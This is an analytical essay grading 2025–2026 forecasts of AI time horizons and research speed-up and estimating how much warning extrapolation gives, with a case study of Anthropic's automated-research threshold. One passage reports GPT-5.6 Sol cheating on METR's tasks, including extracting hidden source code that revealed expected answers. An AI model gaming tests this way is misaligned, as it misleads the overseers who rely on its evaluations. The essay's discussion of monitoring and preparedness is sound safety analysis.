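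Malo and colleagues' own forecasts are a better test. They extended two trends in October 2026, after GPT-6 Astra was released but before METR published the model's horizon. The trend through models since 2023, with a doubling time of 129 days, reached 40 hours three months too late, and the trend since 2019 reached it 14 months too late. Their data ended with models released in April and left out any with a horizon above 16 hours, so a three-month error is a good result.

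### Forecasters who adjusted the line

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt saw fairly strong arguments for very fast progress that year. AI companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and he thought they might also get much larger training runs to work. Such progress could have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, and the frontier did not pass eight hours until Claude Opus 4.6, six months later. Greenblatt had called the faster pace plausible, not likely, so the miss is only weak evidence about how good his probabilities were.

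After the miss, Greenblatt expected the horizon to double about every 170 days for the next two years, reaching two weeks around the start of 2028. He also lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. But growth sped up, and by September 2026 the frontier horizon was more than three times as long as his new rate implied.

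Part of that error came from the data he had. Greenblatt noticed that progress since OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, looked close to the historical rate. On METR's old suite, the doubling time from o3 to GPT-5 was indeed about 204 days, but on METR's revised suite of January 2026 it was 137 days. A slope from two models is too noisy for either figure to deserve much weight. Still, some of the slowdown Greenblatt saw was due to the choice of tasks. Starting from GPT-5's revised horizon also reduces his error for September 2026 from 1.7 doublings to 1.1.

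On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast what the longest horizon would be at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours in case the recent, faster trend was real, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours.

The forecast looked doubtful within weeks. In February, a single release, Claude Opus 4.6, reached an estimated horizon of 12 hours, halfway to Cotra's median. The estimate was very uncertain and Cotra didn't take it literally, but the model had also solved most of the suite's longest tasks at least sometimes, and four of them reliably. In March, Cotra concluded that after ten more months of such progress, agents were unlikely to still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks. Cotra's new guess was a horizon of more than 100 hours, though it might not be possible to measure one that long.

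In spring 2026, the longest time horizon in METR's series was 17.4 hours, an unreliable estimate for a model released in April. When METR (2026) began measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and counted cheating. It caught this model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

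The 40 hours reported in November match Cotra's 80th percentile from January. If horizons have kept doubling every 3.6 months since September, the best model at the end of December will be near 80 hours. The January median would then be 1.7 doublings too low and the March guess only 0.3 doublings too high, so Cotra's revision would be a large improvement, even though it followed a single noisy measurement. Greenblatt had also revised after a single new model, but in the wrong direction.

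### *AI 2027* gets opposite grades

*AI 2027* includes many dated predictions so that its authors could check them later. Their follow-up for the AI Futures Project, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), calculates how fast reality was moving relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. This is an average over categories of prediction, chosen to keep the seven predictions about computing power, out of 15 in total, from dominating. The individual predictions have a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84.

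The scenario was most clearly wrong about the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%, and it was still only about 81% at the end of the year. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than the scenario's leading company did, but its revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. Most of the qualitative predictions held up, such as that coding agents would be useful but unreliable. However, the scenario overestimated the leading company's advantage over its rivals, which the authors now put at zero to two months instead of three to nine.

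In *Checking in on AI-2027*, from early autumn 2025, an outside reviewer judged the scenario's predictions for mid-2025 substantially vindicated, with reality about one month behind. At the pace of 0.65 estimated by the scenario's authors, reality would have been about two months behind by then. By August 2026, the authors had raised their estimate of the pace to roughly 0.7 to 0.9.

The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which curve the authors use. In early 2026, METR's 80% horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the authors' April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

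Even the slower trajectory climbed steeply after that, with the 80% horizon reaching about 120 hours, or three work weeks, by the end of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes in February, so the frontier 80% horizon would have needed to double every seven weeks for the rest of the year. METR estimated an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for the model released in April, between a fifth and a sixth of its 50% horizon. Applying the same ratio to GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon gives an 80% horizon of about seven hours, four doublings short of the scenario's 120 hours.

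Research, however, has sped up sooner than *AI 2027* predicted. Lifland and colleagues infer a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's assessment of Anthropic, and it came five months earlier than in the scenario. Mowshowitz also estimates that progress is several months ahead, but he relies on the same assessment, so his estimate is not independent confirmation.

The scenario had AI reaching an uplift of 1.9 by the end of 2026, but that figure covers only software research, while the 1.7 figure covers overall AI progress. If software accounts for half of AI progress, as the 2025 forecast assumed, a software uplift of 1.9 makes overall progress 1.45 times as fast. Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast requires a software uplift of 2.4.

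AI seems to be speeding up research more than the scenario predicted, even though the tasks it can complete are much shorter than predicted. Anthropic's internal models may have longer horizons than public ones, and METR's estimate of the speed-up may be too high. If neither explains the difference, the scenario overestimated how long a horizon AI needs before it speeds up research substantially. A forecaster who expected no acceleration before a 120-hour horizon would have missed it even with a perfect forecast of task length.

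FutureSearch, which predicted the latest date of the three forecasts published with *AI 2027*, erred in the other direction. According to Longterm Wiki, FutureSearch thought commercial success was taking priority over the race to AGI, because most AI companies were not devoting resources to internal uses of AI that would speed up progress. METR's findings count against that view, at least for Anthropic.

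The AI Futures Project's newer model also missed the acceleration. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model put its probability below 4%. That forecast covered less than three months, and METR's measurements go back to October 2025. Much of the error was therefore in the estimate of how much AI was already helping in August, and an error like that can make a forecast fail within a quarter even if the model's equations are sound.

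This outcome is an estimate. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were only about 1.3 times the earlier rate. If it were, and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's share would be a factor of 1.24, and the August forecast would look much less wrong.

### Forecasts of benchmark scores

People forecast benchmark scores for years before METR proposed time horizons, and the early attempts went badly. In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to be 12.7% by mid-2022, but it was 50.3%. Two of the four results fell outside their 90% intervals. They did overestimate how quickly AI would improve at resisting inputs designed to fool it.

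AI researchers' forecasts for more distant milestones also shifted earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart.

Forecasts for 2025 were much better. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of 421 people, mostly early in their careers and recruited online. Half expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030.

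| Measure | When forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

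The forecasts were less bold than the starting scores suggest, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best score on SWE-bench Verified to about 72% and on FrontierMath to 24%. The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and a stronger model might have scored higher.

The forecasters' written reasons show when extrapolation helped. On RE-Bench, people who relied more on past rates of improvement tended to forecast scores between 0.9 and 1.2, close to the result, while some others predicted scores above 1.82, the estimated maximum. On Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, many forecasters argued that the benchmark was hard or that companies would avoid publishing high scores, rather than extending the trend. Many did extrapolate revenue, assuming it would grow two- to threefold a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

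In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected them later, so forecasting accuracy didn't favor either side of the dispute about automation. As Epoch AI points out, even a high score on RE-Bench would not mean that AI can automate research.

### Do the errors lean one way?

All the forecasts of task length that continued a past growth rate were too low. These misses are not independent, because growth sped up in 2024 and every forecaster who gave weight to the earlier years missed for that reason. The forecasts that were too high, or look too high so far, were Greenblatt's eight hours, the *AI 2027* trajectory and Cotra's guess in March, which all allowed for growth to speed up further. If growth slows, forecasts that extend the current trend will all be too high.

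METR's intervals were too narrow. Its 95% interval for the doubling time was 171 to 249 days, but the horizon doubled every 119 days on the same suite between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. METR's 80% interval for a month-long horizon begins in late 2028, and at the current rate frontier models would reach that horizon more than a year before then.

Unlike METR, Cotra allowed for a change in the growth rate. The result so far is at the 80th percentile of Cotra's forecast, the upper edge of the 60% range. One outcome in five should land above that, so this is not a sign of overconfidence. Kokotajlo's 4% looks worse, but one surprise cannot show whether a forecaster's probabilities are wrong in general.

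Among simple and complex models of task length, straight lines with a doubling time of about four months have had the smallest errors. The superexponential trajectory behind *AI 2027* was on track in February 2026 but four doublings too high by September. That trajectory came from the runs in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and it was never the central forecast. Lifland's overall median at the time was 2030.

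A forecaster who follows the rule "draw a straight line" also has to decide where the line starts. METR's two lines from March 2025 used much the same data, and 18 months later they were two doublings apart. Complex models have the advantage of predicting research speed, for which there was no long data series to extend, but so far the most detailed model's predictions of it have been poor. Greenblatt's judgment, a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, was also too low if METR is right.

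### Forecasts of automated research

Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They recommend that institutions independent of the forecasters and AI companies systematically compare influential models with outcomes. Forecasters mostly grade their own predictions. The AI Futures Project scored its own scenario, and OpenAI used its own measurements to conclude that it had met its September 2026 goal of an AI research intern. That goal is one of the few dated predictions about automating research that have come due, but it was a company target rather than an extrapolation from a trend.

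The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and by November he and his colleagues all thought 2027 was likely. These revisions show how strongly forecasters react to new evidence, but nobody can tell which date was closest until the outcome is known.

The next prominent forecast to come due is Anthropic's. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines the forecast, which the company sent to the US government in March 2025. Anthropic expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. METR's finding about the limits of AI working alone on model training is evidence against the forecast in one field. Unlike a 40-hour time horizon,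 which can be measured with a suite of tasks, matching Nobel Prize winners has no agreed test, so people may still disagree after the deadline about whether Anthropic was right.

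## How much warning can an extrapolation give?

Advance notice is the time between a credible forecast that AI will cross a threshold and the crossing itself. It matters because a company may need time to build monitoring for its AI agents or tighten its security, and a government may need time to pass a law. To decide when to begin, they need the forecast crossing date, but they also have to allow for the chance that it is wrong and for the age of the data behind it.

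### When to start preparing

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to cross a threshold in nine months, with an 80% interval from 4 to 20 months. Nine months from December 2026 is September 2027, one of the dates the AI Futures Project got for a Superhuman AI Researcher, though the interval here is only an example. It stretches much further above the median than below it, but the ratios are nearly equal, since nine is 2.25 times four and 20 is 2.2 times nine. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, has this shape. The chance that AI crosses within t months is then

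P(T ≤ t) = Φ( ln(t/m) / σ )

where T is the wait, m is its median, σ sets how wide the forecast is, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point. The middle 80% of a bell curve lies within 1.28 standard deviations of its center, so this interval implies σ = ln(20/4) / (2 × 1.28), or about 0.63.

If a company needs six months to prepare and starts today, the formula gives a 26% chance, Φ(−0.64), that it will be too late, even though the median forecast date is three months after it would finish.

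A simple rule is to start preparing as soon as the chance of being late, meaning that the crossing comes before preparations are finished, exceeds a chosen level. By this rule, a company that accepts a 20% chance of being late should already have started, while one that accepts 30% can wait a little longer.

Now suppose the forecast's data are two months old because running the tests and publishing the results took time. A company that starts today will be ready eight months after the date of the data. The chance of a crossing by then is 43%, so both companies should have started already.

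A more precise forecast would help, but delay would remove much of the benefit. With the same median and an interval from 6 to 13.5 months, the delay would raise the chance of being late from 10% to 35%.

### Where the time goes

METR takes at least one or two weeks to measure a model. The roughly 1,000 test runs should in theory take about a day, but the software or the tasks break, METR has to restart runs, and people then check for cheating. Unreleased models need extra work, such as access controls.

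Publication can take much longer. METR publishes a horizon only once the model is public and METR has an estimate it considers reliable. It tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and listed the result on May 8, a delay about as long as that in the example. It then had no measurements for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

| Information | What it describes | Publication | Delay |
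|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | a model released in February 2026 | February 20, 2026 | about two weeks |
| Time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview | a test in March 2026 | May 8, 2026 | about two months |
| Time horizon of Gemini 3 Pro | a model released in November 2025 | February 3, 2026 | over two months |
| Anthropic's August risk report | models as of July 15, 2026 | August 14, 2026 | one month |
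| METR's review of that report | models as of July 15, 2026 | November 5, 2026 | nearly four months |

Companies also use their models before anyone outside can test them. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues covers only public models. Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that by July 15 Anthropic had an unreleased model, called Model 2, that scored above Claude Mythos 5. If internal models are two months ahead of public ones, an outsider who relies on public measurements loses another two months of warning. Six months of preparation would then end ten months into the forecast, and the chance of being late would rise to 57%. The two-month lead is a guess, because companies don't publish how far ahead their internal models are.

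Measurements of research speed come even later. METR published its assessment of Anthropic in November, thirteen months after the start of the period in which it found faster progress.

### Late alarms and false alarms

A forecaster can calculate the chance of being late, but someone else has to decide what chance is acceptable. For a company that needs six months to prepare, this table shows how long the median wait should still be when preparation begins. It assumes that the width of the forecast's interval stays proportional to its median.

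| Accepted chance of being late | No delay | Two-month delay | Four-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 months | 18 months | 22 months |
| 25% | 9 months | 12 months | 15 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 8 months | 10 months |

At the 10% level, each month of delay means the company has to start more than two months earlier. This is because it has to protect against the fastest tenth of outcomes, in which AI crosses the threshold in less than half the median time.

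If a company starts preparing early, most alarms will look false. With a two-month delay, a company that accepts a 10% chance of being late will typically finish preparing ten months before it needs to. If it accepts a 25% chance, it will typically finish four months early. If the probabilities are right, a company that starts exactly at the 10% level could have started later in nine cases out of ten.

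The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Better monitoring is still useful if AI crosses the threshold a year later than expected, but a company that pauses training gives up progress every week it waits. People may also start ignoring alarms after several false ones. It therefore makes sense to accept more false alarms for measures that take few resources and can stay in place than for disruptive ones that have to end.

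In the nine-month example with a two-month delay, waiting one more month raises the chance of being late from 43% to 50%. Starting now is therefore worthwhile if being late would be more than about 14 times as bad as a month of unnecessary preparation. But the extra month might bring a better measurement, which is a reason to wait when preparation is burdensome.

### Anthropic's threshold in 2026

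Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the best available test of how much warning people get in practice. In its February risk report, Anthropic judged the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research to be very low. The model had saturated its tests, so the judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

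In its May review, METR agreed with the conclusion, but it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's evidence. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR instead relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It asked Anthropic for more leading indicators, which are measurements that change before the overall pace of progress does.

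Under Anthropic's current policy, which took effect in July, an observed or expected doubling of the pace of progress can meet the threshold if automation plausibly explains much of it. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Zinner interprets this doubling as what METR calls Anthropic's early warning threshold.

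Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed on August 14 and acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic kept its rating for the risk from automated research at "low", but according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it seemed noticeably less confident than before because the best task-based tests had saturated.

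Anthropic was less certain in the private version that METR read. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

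The public wording, "not yet" two, was accurate but gave outsiders little help with planning. It would also have been accurate for a factor of 1.2, which would have suggested much more time before the doubling than 1.97. In August, readers of the private version had better warning of the doubling than anyone who had only public data and a forecasting model.

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described the model's effect on research progress as "in line with current trends". This comparison cannot show whether the trend itself has become steeper. If progress has been twice as fast for a year, an ordinary new model will be on trend. To detect a doubling, a company has to compare each model with the rate of progress before the doubling began.

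Within two weeks, Anthropic's leaders described the change more starkly. On September 12, Amodei said a drastic speed-up dated from "roughly this summer". Later that month, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to tell investors about its risks. Zinner compared three versions of its filing. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

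In its review, published on November 5, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it, so METR mainly objected to how confidently Anthropic had publicly ruled out that possibility.

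A day later, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's findings seemed to satisfy Anthropic's own wording of it, though Cotra had not taken part in the assessment or seen the unredacted report. Cotra's conclusion does not contradict the doubts about July, because it is about November.

On November 9, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a second amendment to its filing, it announced that it had determined that the threshold was met. Anthropic explained that the determination reflected its overall pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not its observations of current ones. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

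Zinner considers the two documents compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic's research is heading. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disagrees with the decision about the model, given METR's findings a few days earlier. Mowshowitz also complains that Anthropic judges each moderately better model without explaining what result would have triggered a threshold. Without a stated level, outsiders can't extrapolate a trend to estimate when a model will reach it.

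How much notice the public had depends on which crossing date is right. If Anthropic crossed the threshold by July 15, all of these statements came too late. If it crossed on November 10, the warning that it "may imminently meet" the threshold gave the public eight days' notice. The August report came 88 days before November 10, but Anthropic did not say in it when it expected to reach a factor of two.

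The November determination could still give outsiders advance warning, because Anthropic based it on a forecast that it would cross the threshold. But the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from sharing the company's forecasts, so outsiders don't know how much time they have.

Anthropic's response is also unsettled. Its policy includes a plan to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for threats from employees or from AI systems. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and more systematic tests of whether its models pursue the intended goals. It separately lists stricter measures for the whole industry, and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". On November 10 it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

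Deciding on the response in advance would gain as much time as measuring faster. In the nine-month example, cutting preparation from six months to four lowers the chance of being late from 43% to 26%, the same reduction as removing the two-month delay.

### How much notice did earlier forecasts give?

METR expected AI to automate a substantial part of AI research at a horizon of "tens of hours", and 20 hours is at the low end of that range. Extending METR's March 2025 trend, with a doubling time of seven months, gives a 20-hour horizon in September 2027, ten months after Anthropic's determination. A doubling time of four months, roughly what METR found in its most recent data, gives August 2026. Frontier models appear to have passed 20 hours sometime between April and September 2026, though the measurements from spring are unreliable.

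So in March 2025 the faster trend made it possible to forecast this about 17 months ahead, but METR had much less confidence in that trend than in the slower one. The decision rule can take both trends into account. Someone who gave them equal weight would have estimated a 50% chance of a 20-hour horizon by August 2026. If that person needed six months to prepare and accepted a 25% chance of being late, they would have started in February 2026. Someone who trusted only the slower trend would have started in March 2027.

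*AI 2027* also gave long notice. It was published 19 months before METR's assessment, and its date for when AI would make progress 1.7 times as fast was only five months too late. Anyone preparing for the speed-up would have needed to allow for an error of about half a year to be ready in time.

The forecast closest to the event gave the least warning. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%, too low to prompt action at any level in the table above. The decision rule depends on the early end of the distribution, so an overconfident forecast can do more harm than one with a poor median and a wide interval.

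### Who requires a forecast?

Companies' safety frameworks mostly require tests rather than forecast dates. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework describes "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold". The alert is meant to go off when a model may reach a dangerous capability level before the next tests. This resembles the decision rule, but it covers only the time between tests, so the alert comes too late if safeguards take longer than that to build.

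OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gives two indicators of fully automated AI research. The "leading indicator" is an AI agent that is a superhuman research scientist. The "lagging indicator" is a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Several generations of models might have passed by the time OpenAI could confirm the lagging indicator. The leading indicator could come earlier, but it also describes an AI that already exists.

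The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring an extrapolation. Companies can sign this voluntary code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories define tiers of systemic risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached. They may give these estimates as ranges or probability distributions, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

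The decision rule needs a probability distribution, and a company can base its estimate on internal models, which avoids much of the delay that outsiders face. But the companies choose the tiers, so their forecasts may refer to different thresholds. Companies send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office and have to publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office could therefore get months of notice that the public does not get.
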